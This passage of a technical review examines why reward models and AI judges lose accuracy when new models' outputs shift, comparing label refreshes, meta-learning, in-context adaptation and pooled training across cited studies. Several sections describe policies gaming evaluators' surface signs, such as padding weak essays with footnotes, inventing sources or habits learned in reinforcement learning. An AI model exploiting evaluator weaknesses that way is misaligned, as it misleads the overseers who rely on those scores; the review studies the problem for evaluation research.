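New questions lowered judges' scores more than new models did. In 17 of 18 cases on DeepScaleR, judges scored lower on new problems than on new responses to problems from their training data, usually by 2 to 6 points and at worst by 10.2. The comparison probably overstates how well the judges handle familiar problems, since they could easily have memorized answers during three passes over GPT-4o's explanations. Still, it suggests that a refresh should include new prompts as well as new outputs. Nie and colleagues saw something similar when training a policy. Their measure of how deeply users engaged rose 10.6% more with prompts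 from the latest model's traffic than with prompts from earlier versions.

### Outdated judges or harder pairs

The future-proofing measure compares a judge's accuracy on two test sets, so accuracy could drop simply because the strong models' pairs are harder to judge. The weak and strong sets use the same problems, which rules out differences in the problems as a cause, but a strong model's wrong answer may still contain a subtler mistake.

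The raw scores justify the concern. Before any training as judges, the same three language models already scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on strong responses than on weak ones. They hadn't learned from either set, so outdated judge training can't explain the gap. Their average gap was about 3.5 points, nearly the same as the average loss of 3.6 points for the nine weak-trained judges.

But if difficulty were the whole explanation, strong-trained judges would also do worse on strong responses. Eight of the nine did better on them, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose strong pairs cost every trained judge d points, and training on the same kind of responses as in the test is worth m points. Then, averaging over the nine judges,

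weak-trained judges' loss on strong responses = m + d ≈ 3.6

strong-trained judges' loss on weak responses = m − d ≈ 1.6

which gives m ≈ 2.6 and d ≈ 1.0. If training on matching responses is worth the same in both directions, roughly 70% of the average loss came from the mismatch and the rest from harder pairs.

The refresh advantage, which averaged 4.1 points, avoids most of this problem because it compares two judges on the same test set. Most of the gain came from training on the kind of response the judge would later see. If strong responses were simply better training material, perhaps because judges learn more from subtle mistakes, judges trained on them should also have been better at judging weak responses, but on average they were 1.1 points worse.

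The effect is real but modest compared with the effects of other choices a developer makes. Llama-3.1-8B trained on outdated responses with the combined recipe got 55.3% of strong pairs right, while the same model trained on current responses with DPO alone got 40.9%. An outdated Mistral-24B whose training included DPO beat every up-to-date judge a third its size. A defender of broad pretraining could reasonably answer that the company should get a better judge before paying for new labels.

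### What a partial update recovers

Retraining from scratch for every new model is expensive, so Singh and colleagues also tried giving the weak-trained DPO judges one more pass of training, this time on strong responses. By the future-proofing measure this worked well. The losses on strong responses shrank from 5.5, 1.6 and 3.2 points to 2.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The accuracies themselves tell a different story:

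| DPO judge, on strong responses | Weak-trained | Further trained | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

The update recovered a little under half of the available gain for Llama-3.1-8B, none of it for Ministral-8B and about a sixth for Mistral-24B. Ministral's loss shrank only because its accuracy on weak responses fell by 1.1 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit of full retraining over a partial update largely disappears, but the figures they rely on measure how much the further-trained judges improved over the weak-trained ones. Those improvements are close to zero for two judges, so the update did little for them.

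A looser DPO setting, which let the judges move further from where they started, raised Llama-3.1-8B to 38.4% but left the other two judges worse than before the update, at 53.1% and 62.4%. The number of labels did not limit the update, which used about as many labeled pairs as full retraining but roughly a third of the training steps. Longer training might have recovered more.

People who favor meta-learning or unlabeled adaptation can agree that new data help. If a partial update can close most of the gap, they can argue that the remaining question is how few labels it needs. The update in this study didn't close most of the gap, but that result can also support meta-learning, which exists because ordinary training often leaves a model at a poor starting point for further learning. A judge trained to adapt might have gained much more from the same extra pass. Singh and colleagues tested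 only ordinary judges, so their results can't show whether it would have.

They also didn't vary the number of new labels. Their tasks all have answers that a program can check, and developers need a judge least for such tasks. Their newest response-writing model dates from March 2025, so the study can't show how much worse a judge would do on models from late 2026. "Weak" and "strong" also match "old" and "new" only roughly, since Ministral-8B, in the weak group, came out a month after two of the strong models.

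### How few new labels might be enough

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, provide some evidence about the number of labels. At Google DeepMind they trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from preferences in four ways:

- Offline: collect all the labels on the starting policy's answers, then train the reward model and policy once.
- Periodic: after every 25,600 labels, retrain both from scratch on everything so far, and collect the next labels on the new policy's answers.
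- Online: adjust both slightly after every 64 labels.
- Online with chosen questions: do the same, but ask only about the pairs where a label should be most informative.

To choose those pairs, the researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random initial weights. The networks' predictions tend to differ where the existing labels provide little information. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and the system requests a label for the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the networks. For example, when a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the system would select "positive" and "Neutral" for comparison over "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

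This last method reached its win rate with fewer than 20,000 labels, which is fewer than the periodic method uses before its first refresh. Offline training used 200,000 labels to reach the same win rate. The often-quoted thousandfold reduction in labels is an extrapolation to a million labels.

The result supports continual refresh and weakens the argument that refresh must be expensive. It doesn't show how many labels an existing evaluator needs for a new model, because the count covers training from the start. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels and judged the final policies in place of humans, who are less consistent. The researchers measured how good the policy became, not how accurately the reward model trained on those labels ranked the policy's latest answers.

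Checking an evaluator may take more labels than adapting it. With 50 labeled pairs and a true accuracy near 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

so a loss of 4 points, about what a refresh recovered on average in the shelf-life study, would usually go unnoticed. Bringing the standard error down to 1 point takes about 2,100 pairs. Disagreement among annotators makes this harder. When Nie and colleagues scored reward models against one randomly chosen annotator per pair, training appeared to improve accuracy by 2.4 points at most. On pairs where three annotators agreed, it improved accuracy by roughly 4 to 6 points.

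An evaluator may sometimes need no new labels. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on a judge's estimates of the probability that each answer was correct. The judge had seen none of this policy's answers when the researchers calibrated it. Across 25,600 answers from the policy as it changed during training, the judge's estimates differed from the actual frequency of correct answers by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 14.1 for a baseline judge built on the same language model. The gap between reward and actual correctness stayed flat throughout training, and the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy.

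This is direct evidence that a judge can stay reliable after the policy's behavior changes from what the judge was trained on, at least over one training run with a small policy. The researchers could establish this because they had an answer key to label all 25,600 answers. A developer whose policy writes essays or gives advice has no such key, and would have to pay people to label a sample to learn whether its own judge had also stayed reliable.

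## Whether training tasks can cover shifts that have not happened yet

An evaluator that has practiced on five past models may then face a sixth. The sixth model might only recombine the misleading habits of the first five, or it might do something none of them did, such as inventing sources. Practice should help a great deal with recombined habits, but it is much less clear why it should help with invented sources. This is the first point on which the four views disagree.

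### The shared-subspace model

Learning theory has a simple model that makes the question exact. Describe each answer by d features, and suppose that the reward in every task is a weighted sum of them. The weights differ between tasks, but they always combine the same r directions, b₁ to bᵣ, where r is much smaller than d:

weights for a task = α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + αᵣbᵣ

The rewards of this form are exactly the linear combinations of the r directions. The base functions in Meta Reward Modeling play the same role as these directions. An evaluator can learn the directions from old tasks, and then has to learn only the r coefficients for a new task.

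Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, prove how much this saves. Their theorem concerns regression, in which each example comes with a numerical score instead of a comparison. Suppose the old tasks provide n₁ examples in total and the new task provides n₂. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error on the new task is at most about

d × r² / n₁ + r / n₂

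Learning the new task from scratch gives an error of about d / n₂. With d = 1,000 features and r = 10 shared directions, 100 new examples bring r / n₂ down to 0.1, while learning from scratch takes 10,000 to reach 0.1. This saving requires many examples from the old tasks, since the other term in the bound needs about a million of them to become equally small. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar bound that needs roughly a tenth as many old examples in this case.

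One simple algorithm for finding the directions starts by multiplying each old example's features with each other to form a d-by-d table. It weights each table by the square of the example's score, averages the tables over all tasks, and keeps the r strongest directions in the average. Directions that matter in some task tend to produce large scores, so they stand out. This can work even when no single task has enough data to be learned separately, as is usually the case with individual users.

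The guarantee requires diverse tasks, in a specific sense. Let α be a task's list of coefficients, and define

ν = the smallest value, over all directions v of length 1, of the average of (α · v)² over the old tasks

Then ν must be greater than zero, so that every shared direction carries some weight in at least one task. If ν is zero, the old data contain no information about one of the directions, and as Tripuraneni and colleagues point out, no algorithm can recover it, even from unlimited data on those tasks.

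*MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations* (2022) shows that task diversity also helps MAML and its last-layer variant, ANIL, find a shared representation. Results from experiments with neural networks are more mixed. The paper cites two studies in which greater effective diversity improved a range of meta-learners, and another that found no harm in reducing it.

### A direction missing from practice

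Suppose three features describe how two answers differ: directness, detail, and whether the cited sources exist. The true reward gives them weights of 0.6, 0, and 0.8, so real sources matter most. But the training tasks covered only directness and detail, and when the evaluator adapts, it can put weight only on those two.

Let all three features vary equally and independently across pairs of the new model's answers, following a normal distribution. The best reward within the span is then any positive multiple of (1, 0, 0). Two rewards disagree about a random pair with probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. Here the cosine of the angle is 0.6, so the angle is about 53° and

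best possible accuracy = 1 − 53/180 ≈ 70%

More labels bring the evaluator closer to this ceiling but never past it. If the new answers differ only in whether their sources exist, the evaluator gives both answers in every pair the same score, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

Adapting all the weights removes the ceiling. If the weights start at (0.6, 0, 0), one label can show that people prefer an answer with 1 more unit of real sources to an otherwise identical answer. With a step size of 0.5, the inner step of MAML then moves the third weight to 0.25, and accuracy over all kinds of pairs rises from 70% to about 83%.

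That single label worked so well because someone had picked a pair that isolated the missing feature. With 1,000 features and 10 learned directions, 990 directions remain, and an ordinary pair differs along most of them at once. Learning from ordinary pairs therefore takes on the order of d labels again, which meta-learning was meant to avoid. A good starting point may still save labels on the familiar part of the reward.

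A direction can be missing from the training data for two reasons, and Du and colleagues have a separate condition for each. One is the diversity of the tasks' weights, much as above. The other concerns the inputs. For every direction v, and for at least a constant fraction of the old tasks, it requires

variation of old inputs along v ≥ c × variation of new inputs along v

with c greater than zero. The contribution of the old data to the error bound grows in proportion to 1/c. If the company's past models never invented a source, their outputs have no variation in that direction. Then c is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, although people have objected to invented sources all along.

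The input condition is the one that matters for new behavior, and it limits what learned adaptation can add. When the standard is fixed, every past model is a task with the same true weights. If the old outputs vary in all the directions that matter, an evaluator that can represent the standard could learn those weights from the pooled labels and would have little left to adapt. If they don't, practice on those outputs could not have taught the weights for the missing directions. Practice can still help when the evaluator can only approximate the standard, as real evaluators do. The best approximation then differs from model to model, and an evaluator could learn how it usually changes.

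### Adapting from labels in the prompt

MAML adapts an evaluator by changing its weights. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can also adapt to labeled examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer to infer a new person's reward this way. They argue that ordinary preference labels are not enough for this, even in unlimited numbers.

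Their theory covers a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that relates different parts of the input. For each labeled pair, let δ be the difference between the two answers' features, and let z be +1 or −1 depending on which answer the person preferred. The model predicts the preference on a new pair from

score gap = (average of z × δ over the examples) · U × (δ for the new pair)

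where U is a matrix that it learned in training. So it reduces all the examples to one average and decodes that average with the same matrix for everybody.

If the person's true weights are θ and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, then with more and more examples the average approaches

μ(θ) = the average of tanh(½ δ · θ) × δ

The function tanh flattens out, so doubling a person's weights doesn't double μ. For example, if there is one feature and the answers always differ by 1 unit of it, a person with a weight of 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, which gives an average of 0.46. A person with a weight of 3 picks it 95% of the time, which gives 0.91. Multiplying these averages by 2.16 recovers the weight of 1 correctly but turns the weight of 3 into 1.96, which predicts that the second person picks the better answer only 88% of the time. With several features, this uneven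 compression can even reverse a ranking. If each example isolates one of two features and a person's weights are 3 and 1, the model recovers 1.96 and 1. It then wrongly rejects an answer that is 1 unit better on the first feature and 2.5 units worse on the second.

Sun and colleagues prove that for some distributions of features and people, the predicted probabilities stay wrong for certain people however many examples the model sees. They describe adaptation from binary labels as impossible even for expressive transformers. The theorem doesn't support so broad a claim, because the obstacle is the fixed matrix and not a lack of information in the labels. To see this, take any two different rewards, θ and θ′, and compute

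(μ(θ) − μ(θ′)) · (θ − θ′) = the average of [tanh(½ δ · θ) − tanh(½ δ · θ′)] × [δ · θ − δ · θ′]

Since tanh always increases, the two brackets have the same sign, so their product is positive for any pair on which the rewards give different gaps. If the features vary in every direction, such pairs exist, so the average is positive and μ(θ) can't equal μ(θ′). Binary labels can therefore distinguish different rewards. Logistic regression, which fits the weights by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, recovers θ from enough labels. A deeper transformer might do something similar, since earlier researchers have constructed transformers that carry out gradient descent on the examples in their input.

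The theorem allows the failure to occur even for a person from the population the model trained on, so it isn't about missing directions. The worked example with invented sources is harder, because logistic regression on the old outputs would fail there too.

To get around the fixed matrix, Sun and colleagues add response times. They assume a standard model of decision-making in which evidence drifts toward the preferred answer at a speed equal to the reward gap g, with random jitter, until it reaches a threshold. People then decide faster when they have a strong preference. For a given pair,

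average choice = tanh(g/2)

average time = tanh(g/2) / (2g)

so g is half the average choice divided by the average time. With these ratios in place of the bare labels, the compression disappears, and one matrix works for any θ. The guarantee requires many people with the same reward to answer each pair, so that the averages are reliable.

In a simulation, the researchers drew the people for training from two clusters and the unfamiliar people from a third. The percentages of preferences predicted correctly were:

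| Labels | People | Linear attention | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Familiar | 93.6 | 92.5 |
| Choices only | Unfamiliar | 78.3 | 69.4 |
| Choices and times | Familiar | 87.8 | 90.5 |
| Choices and times | Unfamiliar | 89.1 | 87.5 |

Response times lowered accuracy by a few points on familiar people and raised it by 11 to 18 points on unfamiliar ones. A second experiment used 42 real participants' choices between pairs of foods. For people unlike those in training, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 58.1% to 60.5% with four examples and from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16. Neither experiment tests logistic regression on the same choices, which would show whether the labels or the model caused the failure.

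Sun and colleagues concede that response times may be hard to collect. For an evaluator of a changing policy there is another difficulty. The matrix that their model learns is the inverse of Σ, the covariance of the features in the training pairs. If a new policy changes the covariance to Σ′, the model in effect applies the weights

Σ⁻¹ × Σ′ × θ

If the training features were independent with equal variance, and one of them has four times that variance in the new policy's answers, the model gives that feature four times its proper weight. So the remedy handles a new standard but can fail on new behavior.

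### How varied the practice has to be

The two clusters of simulated people covered a narrow range of tasks, and other experiments suggest that this narrowness alone could cause much of the drop. In those experiments, small transformers are trained from scratch on linear regression. Each task is a list of hidden weights, and the prompt contains examples of inputs and scores. Because the transformers have no broad pretraining, anything they can do on a new task comes from the practice tasks.

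*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of tasks used to train a transformer. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved as if no others existed and did poorly on new ones. It improved as the number grew. More data on the same tasks made it better at new tasks only once the number of tasks passed a threshold, which was between roughly 16,000 and 33,000. With fewer tasks, more data tied it more closely to the tasks it had trained on. These regression problems had only eight features, and the new tasks came from the same distribution as the old ones. Five past chat models look like very few tasks by comparison, although each would supply many prompts and a pretrained evaluator starts with far more knowledge than this transformer did.

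In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how different the training tasks were from one another. Each task was a direction on a ten-dimensional sphere, and the training tasks came from a cap around one pole. Transformers trained on a narrow cap did well only on tasks inside it. Once the cap extended to about 120° from the pole, they did equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. They generalized beyond the training range, but in ten dimensions a cap of that size covers about 94% of the sphere.

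With few examples in the prompt, the narrowly trained transformers beat ordinary least squares, the standard general-purpose method, on tasks inside their cap. They had learned strong assumptions about what a task looks like, which made up for the lack of data on those tasks but caused errors on tasks outside the cap. An evaluator that adapts from a dozen labels may therefore do so partly because its training has ruled out the kind of change that a new policy brings.

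Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, connect these results to the shared-subspace model. They train on tasks from several separate subspaces and test on mixtures that never occur in training. For linear attention, they prove that with long enough prompts the error falls to the level of the noise for any task within the combined span. If the test tasks instead lie at an angle θ outside it, the error approaches

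q × sin²θ + noise

where q is the number of dimensions in the span, and no number of examples brings it lower. A small GPT-2 model behaved the same way in their experiments. In the example with invented sources, the angle is 53° and sin²θ is 0.64, so 64% of the variation in the true reward would remain out of reach.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that when in-context learning seems to handle unfamiliar tasks, those tasks lie within the span of the training tasks. Goddard's results show that being in the span isn't enough in practice. Transformers trained on a 15° cap failed outside it, even though the cap contains enough directions to span all ten dimensions. The training tasks also have to put substantial weight on each direction. For the company, one past model that occasionally invented a source would technically cover the problem but probably wouldn't provide enough practice.

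### Plain training as the rival

Shifts that resemble new behavior have been studied for longer in image recognition. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, each divided into several domains. In most of the datasets, the pictures change between domains but the correct label for a given picture does not. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one held out. To compare nine methods fairly, they gave each the same networks and the same amount of tuning, which took 45,900 training runs in total.

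One of the nine was plain training, which pools all the domains and minimizes the average error. Another, MLDG, uses MAML to practice generalizing from some training domains to others. Average accuracies in percent, depending on where the researchers chose each method's settings, were:

| Method | Chosen on the training domains | Chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time | Chosen on the hidden domain |
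|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| Best of the nine | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

No method beat plain training by more than a point. How the settings were chosen mattered more than the method. The results in the last column can't be achieved in practice because they require labels from the hidden domain. A developer makes the mistake of using such labels by tuning a meta-learned evaluator on the sixth model's labels and then reporting its accuracy on that model.

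Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't rule out a better method, but they point out that every method assumes something stays constant across domains, and that nobody can test this assumption beforehand. They also ask why anyone would expect a network trained only on photographs to recognize cartoons, when the easiest solution is to label a few cartoons. The argument for refreshing evaluators is similar.

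Later work has mostly upheld the result. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of plain training, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still credits the 2020 finding with returning the field's focus to rigorous evaluation. But the 2025 paper also notes that when the labeling rule itself changes between domains, pooling is provably not the best approach, and a method with information about which domain it is in can do better. This fits the evidence on reward models, where meta-learning has shown its clearest gains on new users and languages. Pooled training is much more competitive with meta-learning when the behavior is new but the standard is fixed.

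In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) asked why recent methods score much higher than older ones. The recent methods start from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. Before further training, the researchers measured how closely CLIP's embedding of each test image matched its embedding of the correct label. They then trained on the other domains as usual. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the images that had matched best and nearly zero on some that had matched worst. Recent methods sometimes beat a model trained on the test domain itself on well-matched images, but all methods did poorly on the rest, where recent methods were no better than older ones.

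So training on several domains mostly refined what pretraining had already learned and added little new general ability. If language models behave similarly, an evaluator's chance of catching an invented source depends more on whether pretraining linked such sources with bad answers than on how varied its training tasks were. That would favor broad pretraining over meta-learning, but it would also mean that an evaluator fails on behavior its pretraining did not cover.

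The methods in these image experiments get no labels from the hidden domain, so the results bear more directly on domain generalization than on few-shot adaptation. Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains robots and other agents to adapt quickly, is closer to few-shot adaptation. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) report in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained this way often work well only on the exact distribution of tasks they practiced on. They instead train a population of policies, each prepared for a different amount of shift, and choose among them once the new tasks arrive. In simulated robotics, this improved adaptation under a wide range of shifts. A developer could likewise keep several evaluators, from one that adapts quickly within a narrow range to one that is built on few assumptions about new behavior, and use the first labels on a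 new model to choose among them.

### Near and far transfer

Real tasks differ by degrees, rather than falling cleanly inside or outside the span as they do in a linear model. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how far learning from a particular example generalizes. They started from 64 competitive programming problems and tested a 4-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on the originals and on four sets of increasingly distant problems. The study is indirect evidence about evaluators, because the model solves problems and doesn't judge anything.

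The model learned from the originals in three ways. It could see a related original with its solution in the prompt, train to imitate reference solutions, or practice with reinforcement learning and a reward for passing the tests. To separate learning from memorizing, the researchers compared the two kinds of training at points where both solved about 60% of the originals. The percentages of problems solved at the first attempt were:

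| Test problems | Untrained | Example in the prompt | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The originals | 26 | 65 | 61 | 60 |
| Same problem, solved in C++ instead of Python | 24 | 57 | 41 | 54 |
| Same problem, told as a different story | 29 | 63 | 31 | 38 |
| Different problem from the same category | 24 | 17 | 19 | 33 |
| Unrelated problem | 22 | 10 | 22 | 35 |

An example in the prompt helped a lot when the test problem was the same problem retold. When the two problems shared only a category, the model did worse with the example than without one. Another table in the paper gives the same-category figure as 10% instead of 17%. Telling the model how the example related to the test problem, and adding a plain outline of the algorithm, raised accuracy on the retold problems from 64% to 80%, but didn't help with different problems from the same category.

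Of the three methods, only reinforcement learning helped at every distance. It gained 13 points on the unrelated problems and 9 on those from the same category. If the gains came from applying lessons learned on particular problems, they should have been larger within the same category, so the distant gains probably reflect a general improvement at programming. In a follow-up with 256 original problems, the methods ended up about equal on the two most distant sets.

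Faster learning again came with weaker generalization. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about the key idea during reinforcement learning, the model reached 60% on the original problems in 60 or 70 steps instead of 170. It did about as well as before on the disguised problems but worse on both distant sets. For an evaluator, a disguised problem might be an earlier model's padding in a new style, and a distant one might be a new way of looking trustworthy. Doing well on the first kind is little evidence that an evaluator will do well on the second.

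### Holding out whole kinds of shift

Most studies of adaptable evaluators choose their test tasks at random from the same collection as the training tasks, so the two sets almost certainly contain shifts in the same directions. Gill and colleagues' test on an unfamiliar benchmark, which their evaluator failed, is a partial exception. A decisive test would withhold entire kinds of shift from the training tasks.

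Suppose researchers collect pairs of answers, labeled to show which is better, for eight kinds of change in a model's outputs, including padding, a more confident tone, flattery, heavier formatting and invented sources. Within each kind, the feature that marks the change should appear about as often in the better answer as in the worse one, so that the evaluator can't pick the better answer just by penalizing that feature. The evaluator trains on seven kinds, adapts to the eighth with 0, 16, 64 or 256 labeled pairs, and then judges new pairs of that kind. The researchers repeat this with each kind held out in turn and choose step sizes and other settings without looking at the held-out labels.

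A second evaluator with the same pretraining should go through the same steps, but with ordinary pooled training instead of meta-learning. Both evaluators should also take the usual test, in which every kind of shift appears in training and only the individual tasks are new. If meta-learning still outperforms pooled training when whole kinds of shift are left out of training, it has taught the evaluator something general about adapting. If it outperforms only on the usual test, the benefit is limited to the kinds of shift used in training, and a developer would do better to put the effort into labels.

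Researchers can only list kinds of shift that they already know about, and descriptions of most of them are probably in a pretrained evaluator's training data. A harder test would instead use the habits that policies develop during reinforcement learning. Researchers would train the evaluator on the habits of several policies, then test it on a later policy whose habits nobody had chosen or described in advance.

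## Whether evaluators learn the standard or its surface signs

An evaluator that had learned the standard itself would need little practice with unfamiliar behavior. Similarly, a history teacher who checks arguments and sources instead of counting footnotes can mark unfamiliar kinds of essays just as well as familiar ones.

A rule that follows a surface sign is exactly as accurate as the sign is reliable. If the better of two old essays has more footnotes 85% of the time, counting footnotes ranks 85% of the old pairs correctly, which would be a very good score for a reward model. If a new policy pads its weak essays with footnotes, so that the better essay has more of them only 40% of the time, the same rule ranks only 40% correctly. Accuracy on familiar outputs therefore can't show whether an evaluator has learned the standard or a surface sign, and the four views disagree for a second time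 about which to expect. People who rely on broad pretraining expect a large model to have learned something close to the standard, while people who favor fresh labels expect it to have learned signs that stay reliable only until the next model comes along.

A judge's explanations give a little evidence of whether it has learned the standard. *R-Align* (2026) used a stronger language model, Gemini-3-Pro, to check whether two judges' reasons agreed with reference judgments. On HelpSteer3, the rate of correct verdicts with unsound reasons was 59.0% for one judge and 40.0% for the other. A written reason may not be what produced the verdict, but these figures give little ground for assuming that a judge with correct verdicts has learned the right standard.

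### Sixty-nine shifts

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) reports an early and unusually broad test. It covers 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for training a reward model and a different one for testing it. Most of the results are for LLaMA-30B, a language model far weaker than today's, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern in them still matters.

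Many of the shifts were simply large, and the reward models coped well. One that had learned from answers to Python programming questions ranked 84% of answers about US history correctly. Another learned from easy visual puzzles and scored 75% on much harder ones. (Clymer and colleagues give the 75% once as plain accuracy and once as a fraction of what the model could reach with training on the hard puzzles.)

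Other shifts were designed to expose a particular mistake. One simplified example asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids an answer in capitals, even though capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often favored the answer that disobeyed such requests. They also favored accurate answers when the instruction asked for an inaccurate one. Zhou and Li found that newer evaluators still have trouble when only the request changes.

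Clymer and colleagues then collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark and compared seven methods on it. The best was Mass Mean Shift, which averages a model's internal activations over good responses and over bad ones, then judges new responses using the direction from one average to the other. Even this method scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

### Text that resembles the internet

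The same reward models could do well on history and badly on a bribe because of what they had learned to favor. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and a text has low perplexity if its average probability per token is high. Roughly speaking, such text resembles the internet text the model was trained on. Clymer and colleagues compared their reward models with a rule that always picks the response with lower perplexity. The reward models agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples, but with the correct answer on only 66%.

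The rule works fairly well on ordinary questions because there are far more ways to be wrong than right, so wrong answers are harder to predict. It fails when an instruction asks for something that people on the internet rarely do, such as turning down $100.

The reward models may not have learned perplexity itself. If they had, they should have relied on it more when it had worked better in their training data, but the correlation was weak (0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that training more easily picks out features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner. They call their evidence for this weak. If they are right, models learn both the standard and its surface signs in pretraining, which also makes some of the signs easier for later training to pick out. Larger models did better on the shifts that were merely large but no better on the probing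 ones, although the largest model tested was only about ten times the size of the smallest.

### What a few hundred labels recover

To find out whether a failure came from missing knowledge, Clymer and colleagues also tuned models on up to 650 examples of the test task itself. The percentages correct for eight combinations of training and test tasks included these:

| Training task | Test task | Trained on the first task only | Lower-perplexity rule | Tuned on the test task |
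|---|---|---|---|---|
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12.4 | 13.8 | 100.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2 | 36.8 | 100.0 |
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42.4 | 18.4 | 95.2 |
| Mathematics | Rewards for disobeying | 45.6 | 48.3 | 91.9 |
| Python | Common misconceptions | 58.8 | 40.7 | 93.9 |
| Visual puzzles | Repeating a user's mistake | 94.4 | 51.6 | 96.8 |

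A few hundred labels were enough to reach over 90% in every row, so the model could represent a rule that worked. This supports both few-shot adaptation and the idea that the model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining. The lowest scores are also encouraging. An evaluator that is right 12% of the time has detected the relevant difference between the answers but usually picks the wrong one, and correcting that takes very little information.

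But the last column can't show that tuning taught the standard. In the third row, every preferred answer is a wrong answer to the underlying question, so a model that learned to prefer wrong answers would score as well as one that learned to follow the instruction. Clymer and colleagues recognized this risk in their tests of flattery, where the correct answers correlated with particular prompts, so they tuned and measured on cleaned versions of some datasets. Cleaning makes the column a better estimate of what the model knows, but for those rows the column no longer measures recovery on the original task.

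They also mixed a few test-task examples into the ordinary training data. For most of the shifts they tried, replacing 6 of 650 examples completely changed how the reward model generalized. Six examples are hardly enough to teach a new concept, but they can make the model use one rule it already represents instead of another. Reversing the old rule everywhere wouldn't have fit the other 644 examples. But the model could still have learned to make the opposite choice only for a certain kind of prompt.

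This treatment did not work when the surface sign was length. In one distribution shift, the preferred answer was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test. In a version where 10% of the training examples contradicted that rule, the reward model still favored short answers in the test. Its training loss fell to almost zero, so it had fitted the exceptions too. Clymer and colleagues suspect that it memorized the exceptions and kept the rule.

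### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this kind of memorization pair by pair. They trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of a preference dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other 5, and all of a user's pairs stayed together so that a reward model couldn't learn a held-out user's tastes. For each pair they then computed

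counterfactual memorization = average P(person's choice) with the pair in training − average P(person's choice) with the pair held out

Suppose a person preferred a one-line answer about the tides to a long one. The 20 reward models that trained on this pair give the person's choice an average probability of 0.90, and the other 5 give it 0.35. The memorization score is the difference, 0.55, so the 20 models predict this choice mostly because they trained on it. Suppose another person preferred the long answer, and the two averages are 0.95 and 0.92. The score is only 0.03, because the models had already learned from other pairs to predict this choice. They might have learned the standard from those pairs, or just to favor longer answers. A low score can also mean that both groups of models got the pair wrong, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analyzed the two averages separately.

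PRISM, which Cai and colleagues also used, supplied about 58,000 pairs with responses from 21 language models. COMMUNITY, a similar collection, supplied 137,000 pairs with responses from one model. A small neural network then predicted the two averages and their difference from features of each pair, such as length, tone, whether the response complied, and who wrote it.

Reward models judged unseen pairs of responses well when the preferred response was longer, more complex or more compliant than the other. They mostly had to memorize pairs in which people preferred a brief answer or a refusal. The models therefore generalized from surface signs, and memorizing the exceptions does not help them judge new ones.

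The reward models also memorized pairs with a strong human preference more than they memorized close calls. Verhoeven and colleagues regard this as a waste, since an obvious preference should be easy to infer from general rules. The PRISM training loss may have contributed, because it included the strength of each person's preference.

The reward models used a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, and trained for three passes, although their accuracy on new data peaked after one. A smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions. The individual scores are noisy because each pair has only five held-out estimates. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

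### A new model's style is a shift

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of the reward models' performance was which language model had written each response, though for memorization, Verhoeven and colleagues rank the strength of the person's preference higher. The reward models' input didn't identify the writer, so they must have detected it from style. They generally scored some models' responses higher, mostly those of the models that people also preferred. They did much worse when a person rejected a response from one of these favored models, especially if they hadn't trained on that pair.

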